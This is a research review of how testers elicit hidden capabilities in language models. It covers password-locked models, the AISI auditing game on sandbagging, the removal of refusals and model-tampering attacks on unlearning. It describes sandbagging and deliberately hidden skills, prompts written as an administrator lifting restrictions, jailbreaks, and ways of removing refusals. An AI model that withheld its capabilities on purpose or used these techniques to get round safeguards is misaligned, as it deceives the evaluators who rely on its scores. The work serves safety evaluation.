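Starting from a base model, which has not yet had safety fine-tuning, does not necessarily avoid refusals. In 2024, *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three small models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful instructions. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals depended on whether a request was harmful and were not just failures to follow instructions.

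Some of these refusals may come from the training data. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were released after ChatGPT, whose refusals had by then spread across the web, and developers may have filtered their pre-training text or added artificial examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. One of the researchers reported in the post's comments that Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and 100% with a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant.

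LLaMA 1 sometimes refused by responding that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, which the researchers call an "incompetent refusal". A tester could easily record such an answer as a lack of knowledge. The model was also weak in general and sometimes just repeated the instruction, so it is hard to know when it was really unable to comply.

The 2026 study found the same obstacle when training base models. Harmless maths examples were enough to teach them to follow instructions on other subjects, but some of the resulting models often refused harmful requests. Applying anti-refusal training to these models often led to more misalignment than applying it to a model that had already been through safety fine-tuning. Starting from a base model therefore has little advantage and may make the side effects worse.

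### From behaviour to lost performance

None of these findings measures how many points a helpful-only model loses. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) comes closest, comparing several open-weight models with their helpful-only versions on both harmless tests and harmful requests. The table gives its results, in per cent, for three sizes of Qwen3. The science test has 448 graduate-level questions, and the maths test has 64 problems.

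| Model | Harmful requests refused | Science | Maths | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89 | 66.9 | 87.1 | 70.9 |
| Jinx version | 0 | 62.6 | 80.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86 | 60.3 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Jinx version | 0 | 59.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 57.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| Jinx version | 0 | 51.5 | 63.3 | 68.6 |

The loss of general ability, which Zhao and Dong describe as minor, varies between models. Maths scores barely changed for the 14-billion-parameter model but fell by nearly 12 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. These scores are noisy because each model tried only 64 problems, four times each. The 7-point drop for the largest model in the table amounts to 18 fewer correct answers in 256 attempts. Without a control trained on harmless data, nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from removing refusals and how much from further training of any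 kind.

A similar loss on a dangerous-capability test would matter mainly for a model already close to a threshold. Refusals can hide much more capability than that, since the original Qwen3-32B refused 89 of 100 harmful requests. Jinx 32B also gave the most egregiously misaligned answers in the 2026 study, so a model can be badly misaligned and keep most of its skill.

*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against a large general loss of capability. Open-weight models with their refusals removed still completed many harmful agent tasks and kept most of their knowledge. But knowledge retention is measured against the original model. An adversary who trains such a model on a particular task may be able to raise its score above the original's, and comparisons with the original cannot detect that part of the elicitation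 gap.

Two readers argued over this distinction in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*. One wrote that refusals in base models are part of the reason a helpful-only model is not a full-strength test, and that testers need to fine-tune the model toward the red team's goal. The other replied that testers could get past refusals with jailbreaks or few-shot prompting, and that fine-tuning to bring out stronger capabilities was a separate matter.

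The reply is right about refusals that testers can see, such as Sonnet 4.5's. It is less convincing about slanted answers, false claims of inability and sandbagging, where the model appears to be trying and testers have no refusal to get past. Researchers can measure how much skill such behaviour hides only if they already know the model's true ability. The UK AI Security Institute has since run such a test, and anti-refusal training failed to restore a hidden skill.

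## Models built to hide a skill behind a password

If fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score from 20 to 45, researchers can't tell whether it has recovered the whole skill or only half, so they can't judge how well the method works. Natural examples don't help much, because researchers know of only a few cases in which a model had a skill and failed to show it. In one, some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

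In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues deliberately hid a skill in language models. They trained the models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. The score with the password is a known ceiling, which a tester without the password tries to reach by other means. Roger had proposed the idea in an earlier post, *Password-locked models*.

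The method also helps researchers tell whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it, which they often can't do in experiments that undo safety training. Before fine-tuning, they can enter the password to confirm that the model already has the skill.

### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the model could just look the words up.

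A capability is hidden from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know the prompt. A skill can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the developer.

This definition of possession covers only skills that a prompt can elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it leaves out skills that fine-tuning could easily elicit, which people with access to the weights could also exploit. The score with the password is a ceiling for prompting, but it may be lower than C(B), the best score an adversary with resources B could reach. An experiment with a locked model tests whether training can recover a skill that some prompt would have shown, but not how far training could raise the score beyond that.

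### How the lock works

The researchers start with two models, a strong one that is good at the task and a weak one that isn't. They write x for a problem and y for an answer, and train a third model to imitate this mixture of examples:

{(x, y) : y from the weak model} ∪ {(password + x + password, y) : y from the strong model}

The finished model answers like the strong model when the password surrounds the problem and like the weak model otherwise. The password is an ordinary sentence that calls the problem special and asks for careful reading. Of the training examples without the password, 80% had a wrong phrase in its place, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would learn to respond to the password rather than to any odd addition.

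Small models often didn't make a meaningful attempt at the task without extra training, so the researchers first trained the weak model to imitate the strong model's answers. They wanted to represent a tester who can at least get the model to try.

| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden skill | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
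| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

MATH is a set of school competition problems that call for written reasoning, and MMLU covers subjects from law to virology. For code critiques, which explain faults in programs, GPT-4 added faults to its own correct programs and described them. The researchers used different problems from each set to lock and unlock a model, and kept a fifth of the problems for the final test.

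The lock worked well. Without the password, the mathematics model got 3% of the MATH problems right, averaged over three broad categories, and with the password it got about 45%. The multiple-choice model scored 35% without the password, not far above the 25% that guessing among four options would give, and roughly 60% with it. (The paper prints the lower scores, while the higher ones are readings from its charts.)

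Prompting generally failed to recover the hidden skill. In the published version of their paper, Greenblatt and colleagues report that the score on the mathematics task stayed low with up to ten solved examples in the prompt, and with two well-known jailbreaks. Paraphrases of the password also failed unless they were very close to its wording. Few-shot prompting failed on the multiple-choice task too, which is unsurprising because the researchers had trained the model to answer badly there even after a correct example.

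These results don't show that training beats prompting in general, because the researchers built the models to resist every prompt except the password and checked that the resistance wasn't brittle. They say the models are poorly suited to judging jailbreaks, because they made no special effort to block jailbreaks. A locked model also gives a bad answer instead of refusing, so a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome.

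### One demonstration, or a few hundred

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. In a talk on the work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, co-author Krasheninnikov (2024) said that eight demonstrations recover most of the original score on MATH.

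A model can't learn mathematics from eight solved problems, so nearly all of the improvement must come from skill it already had. The demonstrations determined which of its two ways of answering it used. This agrees with Donoway and colleagues' finding that revealing a latent skill takes far less information than teaching one.

Multiple choice took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a letter chosen from four carries at most 2 bits of information. That makes at most 600 bits for 300 answers, whereas a full solution can show the model a good deal about how to respond. A single letter is also easier to memorise, and a model can memorise its training answers without changing how it answers other questions.

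Each run of supervised fine-tuning on the long-answer tasks took about one hour on a single H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centres. Neither the computing nor the demonstrations would be much of an obstacle for an adversary who holds the weights and wants to recover a skill hidden this way. But the demonstrations have to be correct, and GPT-4 could supply them here because the tasks were harmless and within its ability.

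The researchers tested whether the results depended on the details of the lock. They replaced the weak model with several others and got very similar results. They also replaced the password with a change of language and format, so that one model solved problems well in English but badly in Spanish with the formulas typed in plain characters. A few demonstrations were still enough to unlock it, even though it had never seen a correct answer in that Spanish format during locking.

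Unexpectedly, training a locked model on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks, even though those answers should have taught it nothing. Perhaps almost any further training disturbs a lock created by fine-tuning. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, so it can explain only a small part of the recovery.

### Training on one kind of problem unlocks others

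A developer who tests for dangerous capabilities may have good demonstrations for only part of what it wants to measure. The researchers simulated this by training on 512 demonstrations from one category of problem and testing on the others. They divided MATH by subject and by difficulty, and MMLU by field. They also password-locked one model on both code and mathematics, then trained it on just one of the two.

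Skill in the other categories usually came back as fully as if the demonstrations had covered every category. Training only on the easiest MATH problems unlocked skill on the hardest ones, and training on code unlocked skill in mathematics. Results on MMLU varied more by field. In another experiment, four demonstrations were enough for strong transfer between categories of mathematics.

To make transfer harder, the researchers gave each category its own password. A model might then have learned several separate locks, each of which would need its own demonstrations. Training on one category still unlocked the others about as well. Some of these locks were poor to begin with, though, as the scores without the right password show:

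| Problems | One password for all | A password for each category |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, by subject | 3% | 3% |
| MATH, by difficulty | 4% | 31% |
| MMLU, by field | 35% | 39% |
| Code and MATH together | 5% | 5% |

When each level of difficulty had its own password, the model still solved 31% of the problems without the right password, presumably because it had trouble telling the levels apart. That left little to unlock, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence of transfer. The code and mathematics result is much better evidence, because the two tasks are easy to distinguish and the model solved only 5% of the problems without the right password.

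Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general idea of answering correctly is more prominent in the model than a narrower one, such as answering correctly in biology. If so, a tester could recover the dangerous skill by training on tasks close to the dangerous one. This would matter most in Clymer's example of a model that sandbags only on collusion between AI systems, and these experiments offer some reassurance about that case.

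The reassurance is limited because the locked models had no mechanism for resisting the transfer. In their post on the paper, Roger and Greenblatt warn that a model that sandbags deliberately might have some control over how it generalises from its training, which would make their results too optimistic. They propose, but did not test, having a red team retrain the model at intervals during elicitation so that an opponent decides how it generalises.

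### Poor demonstrations leave a shortfall

The researchers repeated the training with answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the problems wrong. The locked models then scored higher than Llama 7B but lower, often much lower, than they did with the password, no matter how many of those answers they were trained on. They may have outperformed Llama 7B because it is hard to train a strong model to copy all of a weak one's mistakes.

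A tester without the password would have had no reason to suspect the shortfall, because the score rose past that of the model that wrote the demonstrations and then levelled off, much as it would if the model had reached its limit. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think the Llama 7B result weakens the conclusions that such a test can support.

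Correct demonstrations can also fall short if the model has trouble imitating them. On code critiques, a model trained on GPT-4's explanations still scored far below its score with the password. The strong model had learned this skill partly through reinforcement learning, which taught it to write critiques that scored better than those it produced by imitating GPT-4. Using the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations nearly closed the gap. A real tester couldn't do this, because those critiques come from the skill the tester is trying to find.

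The scoring of critiques was also rough. A critique counted as correct if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of how similar its meaning was to GPT-4's explanation, and the researchers set the cut-off by labelling 50 examples by hand. A sound critique that described the fault differently could be marked wrong. The critique results are therefore less firm than those for code and mathematics, where scoring depended on whether a program passed its tests or an answer was correct.

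### Rewards without demonstrations

Good demonstrations may not exist for the most dangerous tasks, but people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. The researchers therefore tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model started from its locked behaviour and never saw a good demonstration. In expert iteration, their simplest successful method, the model answers a batch of problems, the researchers train it on the best tenth of its answers, and the cycle repeats.

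This recovered most of the hidden skill in code and code critiques if the locked behaviour was good enough to start from. A second method, which repeatedly trains the model to prefer the better of two of its own answers, did about as well. Another standard algorithm, PPO, was hard to get working. Each RL run took about three hours on one processor, compared with one hour for supervised fine-tuning.

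The results were worse on mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at it. This is probably because the model had few correct answers to train on. As a rough calculation, if a model solves 3% of its problems and trains on the best tenth of its answers, at most 30% of those can be correct. A model that solved one problem in 100,000 would usually have no correct answer to learn from. RL failed to restore the skill in a model locked to produce words from a fixed random distribution, because there was nothing to reinforce.

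A short round of fine-tuning on mediocre answers, followed by RL, often reached high scores in fewer steps than RL alone. Poor demonstrations are therefore still useful if someone can grade the results, because they give the model a better starting point for RL. RL can also take a model beyond the best demonstrations available, as happened with the critiques.

However, the grades have to be accurate. In one variation of the code task, the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail reward with GPT-3.5's rating of how good each program looked. The model learned a little faster at first, but its performance eventually got worse because the highest-rated programs were not always correct.

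Roger's earlier experiments had also given mixed results. In *Password-locked models*, he trained four small models to add up lists of single-digit numbers. The models always added short lists correctly but left out the last few numbers of long lists unless they saw the password. Fine-tuning on short lists followed by RL on all the lists barely raised the scores on long ones. Roger thought that more training time and expertise might have solved this task, but he was confident that someone could build a similar one on which RL would fail.

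That failure seems to conflict with the later finding that training on easy mathematics problems unlocks hard ones. A likely explanation is that the lock in the addition task never affected the short lists. The model already handled them correctly, so training on them did not push it to change its behaviour on anything else. In the MATH experiment, the easy problems were locked too, so the model could fit the demonstrations only if it stopped answering badly. If this is right, a tester who trains a model on tasks it already does as well as it can may learn little about the tasks it does badly on purpose.

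RL failed against the models that Jang and colleagues built to resist it in 2026, so it succeeded against the 2024 models partly because of how those models hid their skill. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples worked in both studies.

### From an artificial lock to a real elicitation gap

Ordinary fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo, so a lock created by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to break. The researchers tested this on a toy task with models of 18 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch. Each model had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits, and the weak behaviour skipped half of the 32 functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but they all unlocked eventually, and the number of demonstrations was still small. This is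 helpful evidence, but frontier models are vastly larger and perform far more complex tasks, so the result may not carry over to them.

A more serious difference is that the locked models had trained directly on good answers, so the demonstrations only had to bring out behaviour the models had already learned. Most models that underperform have had no such training. Their best performance on a dangerous task might require combining things they know in a way that no example showed them. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that far more demonstrations may be necessary in that case, and that RL may have no good attempts to reward. They consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about innocent failures of elicitation.

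But skills may also be easier to elicit from a model that isn't trying to hide anything than from a locked one. Roger and Greenblatt note that such a model may generalise very widely from good training in a few areas, as models do when developers train them to be useful assistants. The password experiments can't settle which effect is larger, so they don't show how many demonstrations would be enough for a test of bioweapons knowledge.

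Roger and Greenblatt call the results a "moderate update" against the idea that scheming models could sandbag effectively when developers take countermeasures, at least on tasks like these. Krasheninnikov called the update slight. That view seems easier to defend now that RL has failed to elicit hidden skills from other models, though the evidence for supervised fine-tuning has held up.

Developers who want to deceive an auditor are a separate problem. They could lock a skill behind a password and give the auditor the same model access they use themselves. The auditor's prompts would then not reveal the skill. *Password-locked models* concludes that such access isn't enough to assess a company that is trying to game the rules. Fine-tuning would defeat a simple lock, but a company that controls the fine-tuning could interfere with it, and the 2024 experiments do not cover this case.

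The researchers also did not examine what an adversary could gain from tools, scaffolds, or training runs large enough to teach a model new skills. A group with the weights and a large budget could use all of these, so a tester who has fully recovered a locked skill may still be well short of C(B). In that respect, the experiments understate what training toward an adversary's goal can add.

They also omit the comparison that matters most for helpful-only testing, which is with anti-refusal training, because the locked models attempted every problem and there were no refusals to remove. *The Elicitation Game* later compared anti-refusal training with other methods on models with password-protected skills.

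## The UK AI Security Institute's test of prompts, anti-refusal training and task training

A later experiment on password-locked models did include anti-refusal training, along with prompts and training on the task itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran it with FAR.AI and Anthropic and published it in December 2025 as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests.

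Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless their input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Under the rules, the password had to raise each model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had no hidden skill, but the red team gave them misleading features to arouse suspicion, such as Maple sometimes switching languages while reasoning.

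The red team chose five tests. Three covered multi-step reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond). The fourth, Intercode CTF, had 78 hacking challenges in which the model used software tools to find a hidden piece of text. In the fifth, the model played tic-tac-toe against a program that never made a mistake.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 when it could train them on up to sixteen demonstrations per test. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two underperformers.

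The blue team had a harder job than a developer who only wants an accurate capability score. The team had to decide whether a low score was a sign of hidden skill, while the developer only has to raise the score to match the model's actual ability, whatever made it low. A method that is poor at detecting hidden skill can therefore still be good at eliciting it.

### Seventeen kinds of prompt

The blue team tried few-shot prompting and sixteen additions to the system prompt. Three told the model to do badly, and three were religious texts, including a prayer for wisdom. Five encouraged it to try hard, two were written as if by an administrator lifting its restrictions, and three told it to be a famous scientist or programmer. The team expected that a psalm would not help an honest model program, so any improvement after adding one would be suspicious.

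In practice, models that weren't hiding a skill also improved, sometimes after text unrelated to the task. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. Each model responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use Llama 3.1 8B, the one model it knew to be honest, to decide how much improvement was normal. When the researchers later compared all the combinations of model, test and prompt, the average gain was not significantly larger where a model was hiding a skill.

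The most useful result was that a prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking test by 8 points, which led the team to put the probability that Oak was sandbagging on that test at 75%. The password raised Oak's score by 13 points, so the prompt may have recovered more than half of the hidden skill. But 8 points on 78 challenges is only about six more solutions, and some of that could be luck.

Prompts worked better on Tarun, a cruder model that the red team had prepared for a practice round and that underperformed on programming. A plain instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest reliably restored Tarun's performance and had no effect on the model the red team had made it from. The researchers discovered this only after the round.

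The rules also favoured the red team on prompts by letting it prepare its models against methods that use only inputs and outputs. It made Cedar more resistant to few-shot prompting after seeing that similar models improved a lot when given solved examples. The experiment therefore shows that a determined opponent can defeat prompting, but it is weaker evidence of how well few-shot prompting would work on a model without this preparation.

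### One demonstration of the tested task

For training, the blue team picked a problem from the test that the model usually failed and Claude Opus 4 reliably solved. The team then trained the model repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude's solution. It didn't have time to do this for the hacking test during the game, so the researchers did so afterwards, when they already knew which models were underperforming.

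The table gives scores in per cent for the tests on which the password changed the result by at least five points. The last column shows how the same kind of training affected Llama 3.3 70B, the unaltered model from which the red team made both Cedar and Oak.

| Model and test | Before training | With the password | After one demonstration | Llama 3.3 70B after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
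| Cedar, reasoning | 75 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| Cedar, hacking | 31 | 58 | 59 | 63 |
| Cedar, science | 37 | 45 | 54 | 55 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Oak, hacking | 28 | 41 | 64 | 63 |

In every row, one demonstration brought the model at least to its score with the password. The trained models also finished within four points of the trained Llama. This is a more demanding comparison because the password score is a ceiling only for prompting. Very little of the skill can therefore have remained hidden after training.

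On some tests, the training raised scores by much more than the underperformance had lowered them. Oak's hacking score rose by 36 points with training and by 13 with the password, so a tester who attributed the whole training gain to hidden skill would overestimate that skill almost threefold.

The original Llama's scores help explain the other 23 points. It scored 56% on the hacking test before the red team altered it, while Oak scored 41% even with the password, so the alteration seems to have lowered Oak's score by about 15 points that the password could not restore. The last 8 points took Oak above the original model's usual score. One demonstration raised the original's score by a similar amount, so Llama had apparently been performing somewhat below its best on this test even before the alteration.

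A single transcript probably didn't teach Oak much about hacking. Many of its failures were badly formatted commands to its tools, and a correct transcript shows the right format. The red team suggested that software more tolerant of formatting errors might have closed the gap without training.

The 64% score overestimates what Oak was concealing and what someone with only a chat window could get from it. But a trained version of the model did reach that score, and an adversary who holds the weights could train the model in the same way. For that adversary, 64% is still a lower bound on C(B), though the way the researchers chose their best score inflates it slightly.

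### Gains in models with nothing to hide

The same training also raised the scores of honest models. This table gives the gains in percentage points, with a dash where the study reports no result.

| Model | Reasoning | Programming | Hacking | Science | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | 0 | 2 | – | 10 | 70 |
| Maple | 0 | 0 | – | 5 | 54 |
| Yew | 6 | 0 | 7 | 9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
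| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The tic-tac-toe gains are the clearest case of teaching to the test. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game in the demonstration. Baobab went from 28% to 98% with training, but it may not have become any better at tic-tac-toe. Maple went from 5% to 48% without any training when the blue team put a successful game in its prompt. The team wrongly took that as strong evidence of sandbagging.

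A test of dangerous capabilities could have the same flaw if its tasks had fixed solutions and the demonstrations gave them away.

Baobab's 10-point gain on the science test is harder to explain. One worked answer can't teach a model graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, so the training probably made it better at using what it already knew. The blue team could not distinguish this from sandbagging and still put the probability that Baobab was sandbagging on science at 90%.

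Some of the smaller gains may not be real. The researchers tested each model at six points in its training, including the start, and kept the highest of the six test scores, so a model could never appear to get worse, and chance alone would tend to produce a small improvement.

Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with 300 extra layers that do nothing, gives a rough idea of how much the gains can vary. The two models should be equally capable, but after training on one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B gained 8 points on programming and Yew gained none. The researchers used different training settings, which may explain part of the difference. With that much variation, a 10-point gain on one test is weak evidence of a hidden skill, but Cedar's 28 points and Oak's 36 on the hacking test are much too large to dismiss.

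Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a forum post about the study, trace the confusion to how the red team built its models. A password-locked model can do better when some conditions change, such as its system prompt, and so can an honest model whose full capabilities testers have failed to elicit. Taylor and Bloom conclude that developers may find it easier to train models on demonstrations before testing than to work out which ones are sandbagging. This makes sense for a capability test because the training corrects both sandbagging and incomplete elicitation.

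### Demonstrations of a different task

Developers often can't demonstrate the task they fear most, so the blue team also trained models on one test and scored them on another. Training Cedar on a single science demonstration raised its score by 17 points on hacking and 41 on tic-tac-toe. The password raised its hacking score by 27 points, so one demonstration on an unrelated subject recovered nearly two-thirds of the hidden skill. In the later analysis, training on any test except tic-tac-toe transferred strongly to the others.

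Unlike Cedar, Oak showed almost no transfer between tests in the full set of comparisons. Training it on a reasoning problem improved its reasoning by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. This contrast fits the earlier explanation of Roger's addition experiment. Cedar scored below its password level on all five tests, so training on a correct demonstration from almost any of them pushed it to stop underperforming. Tic-tac-toe was the exception, perhaps because Cedar could fit that demonstration by memorising the winning moves. Oak was not underperforming on the reasoning test, so training it on a better answer there did not change how it handled hacking.

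This result makes the 2024 experiments less reassuring about selective sandbagging. The models in those experiments underperformed on every category of problem. Oak underperformed on one kind of task and did the rest honestly, which is closer to Clymer's example of a model that sandbags only on collusion. Taylor and Bloom call the failure disappointing because demonstrations will be hard to get for many of the tasks that matter.

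Training that fails to carry over from one task to another can also mislead testers. After the first phase, the blue team rightly suspected Oak of sandbagging. But training Oak on reasoning and programming didn't raise its hacking score, so the team lowered the probability that it was sandbagging on hacking from 75% to 45%, and in the final result classified it as honest.

### Thousands of examples of compliance

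The blue team's anti-refusal training used about 4,000 examples of helpful answers to harmful requests. Refusals quickly dropped to nearly zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak improved on the tests, and most scores fell as training went on. Scores fell most on hacking and tic-tac-toe, the two tests that required the model to use tools. The researchers later tried gentler settings and mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve general ability, but this made no noticeable difference.

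The most direct comparison is Cedar, whose hacking score rose by 17 points after one science demonstration but did not rise at all after thousands of examples of compliance. The number of examples mattered less than what they rewarded. Cedar could satisfy the anti-refusal training by giving a helpful but mediocre answer to a harmful request, but to reproduce a correct solution to a hard science problem, it had to use skill that it normally withheld.

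This shows a gap in the argument for relying on a helpful-only model. Clymer asks whether a fault that affects the test would also appear during helpful-only training. Cedar underperformed so broadly that the fault probably did appear there. But the training must also penalise the underperformance to correct it, and training that rewards compliance may reward a weak answer as much as a strong one.

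Another possibility is that any change to the weights could disrupt a password lock, in which case the content of the demonstrations would matter less. The researchers tested something close to this by adding random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak. The best score they found averaged about 9% above the starting score on tests where the models were underperforming, compared with 4% on the other tests. These are relative gains and include the benefit of choosing the best of many attempts. One good demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 90% on the same scale, so its effect can't have come only from disturbing the weights.

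The falling scores leave some uncertainty about what anti-refusal training did. It might have restored a little of the hidden skill but damaged general ability more, so that the results showed only the loss. Scoring the trained models with their passwords as well would have helped to separate the two effects. Either way, a developer who uses the final score has a model that complies with nearly everything but still scores far too low.

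### Why earlier studies found the opposite

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites two earlier works in which anti-refusal training did restore the performance of password-locked models, *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024) and *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Its explanation is that earlier researchers wanted to remove sandbagging and often used training data much more similar to the tests. The blue team needed to avoid improving honest models, so it used less similar data. When it mixed some of a model's ordinary transcripts into the anti-refusal data, the honest Llama 3.1 8B improved by 9 points, and the team abandoned that approach.

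If this explanation is right, the results don't conflict. Anti-refusal training on good answers to questions like those in the test is partly task-specific fine-tuning, because it shows the model what a strong answer looks like as well as teaching it to comply. Its success would then be evidence for training on the task, but little evidence about the effect of removing refusals alone. Nobody has confirmed the explanation by varying only how similar the training data is to the test on the same locked models.

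The results may also depend on how the models underperformed. Cedar and Oak attempted the tests and failed, so anti-refusal training had little refusal to remove. It should work better on a model that hides a skill mainly by refusing to use it.

How well the result applies to real helpful-only models also depends on how closely the training data matches the test tasks. The Institute tested reasoning, programming, science, hacking and a children's game, while its anti-refusal examples answered harmful requests. A developer testing for biological weapons capabilities would probably include harmful biology requests in its anti-refusal data, and if experts or a strong model wrote the answers, the model would also get some training on the task. The blue team's version may therefore be a harsher test of anti-refusal training than a developer's would be. But the developer can't assume this without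 checking the quality of the answers, since short or vague ones would teach the model little besides compliance.

### From Cedar and Oak to other models

The comparison between methods used two underperforming models, both made from Llama 3.3 70B, and one blue team. It shows that anti-refusal training can leave a large amount of skill hidden, but not how often this happens. The finding that one demonstration is enough has more support because it agrees with the 2024 experiments on other models and tasks.

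Both models were also artificial, because the red team trained them directly to underperform and neither had to decide when to do so. A model that sandbagged to serve its own goals might be easier to catch, because it would probably have to reason about when and how to do it. It might also be harder to elicit, particularly if it could recognise demonstrations it had not written, as Clymer feared.

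A reader of the forum post commented that Cedar and Oak probably have no concept of themselves as sandbagging. The reader called this a fundamental limitation and predicted substantially different results for models that do have such a concept. Taylor and Bloom agreed and pointed to another model, Willow, which is more likely to have one. Willow was not ready in time for the game, but they have since released it for others to study.

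Training on demonstrations may also be harder to apply to newer models. Models that reason at length before answering develop their own styles of reasoning, and training them to imitate another model's transcripts could disrupt those styles. If the training damaged the model, a developer might wrongly conclude that the model had little skill to begin with.

The tests all had answers that a program could check, and a stronger model was available to solve them. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, warns that task training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to show a model what perfect performance looks like. Task training also requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often don't have, so they may have to rely on prompts, the method that led the blue team to recommend Cedar for release.

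## Jailbreaks and fine-tuning compared on models with dangerous knowledge removed

The red team knew that Cedar and Oak had hidden skills, but developers sometimes claim that unlearning has removed certain dangerous knowledge from a model. Unlearning lowers a finished model's performance on one subject while trying to preserve the rest. If a little fine-tuning brings the score back, the knowledge was still there and the testers' prompts missed it. Testers who only prompted the model would probably have accepted that the knowledge was gone, because the model did no better than guessing. The original model's score is a rough ceiling on the score fine-tuning can recover, as the password score was for the locked models.

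Like Cedar and Oak, unlearned models typically answer the questions and get them wrong instead of refusing.

### Sixty-five unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions about weapons-related biology. The questions are harmless in themselves but stand in for more dangerous knowledge.

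They then tried eleven ways to bring the knowledge back. Five used prompts, including some found by automated searches for text that raises the score. Each prompt had to work on any question, so it could not succeed by giving away a particular answer. The other six methods changed the model itself. Two altered its internal activity, one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it on either general encyclopedia text or biology papers.

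To compare the unlearning methods, Che and colleagues gave each version a score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio score − chance)

A score of 1 means that the model can only guess on the dangerous subject and has lost no other ability. Representation rerouting, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the subject, came closest, at about 0.96. WMDP-Bio accuracy started 45 points above chance and fell by 44, while general ability fell by about 1, so the score was (44 − 1) ÷ 45.

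The table shows the best version from each method. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%, and the last gives a quality rating for long answers on ordinary subjects.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best change to the model | Long answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
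| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack and proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Prompts recovered 2 of the 44 points that representation rerouting had removed, while changing the model recovered 40. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that rerouting worked almost perfectly. Tamper attack resistance was the only method that withstood both kinds of attack, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluently.

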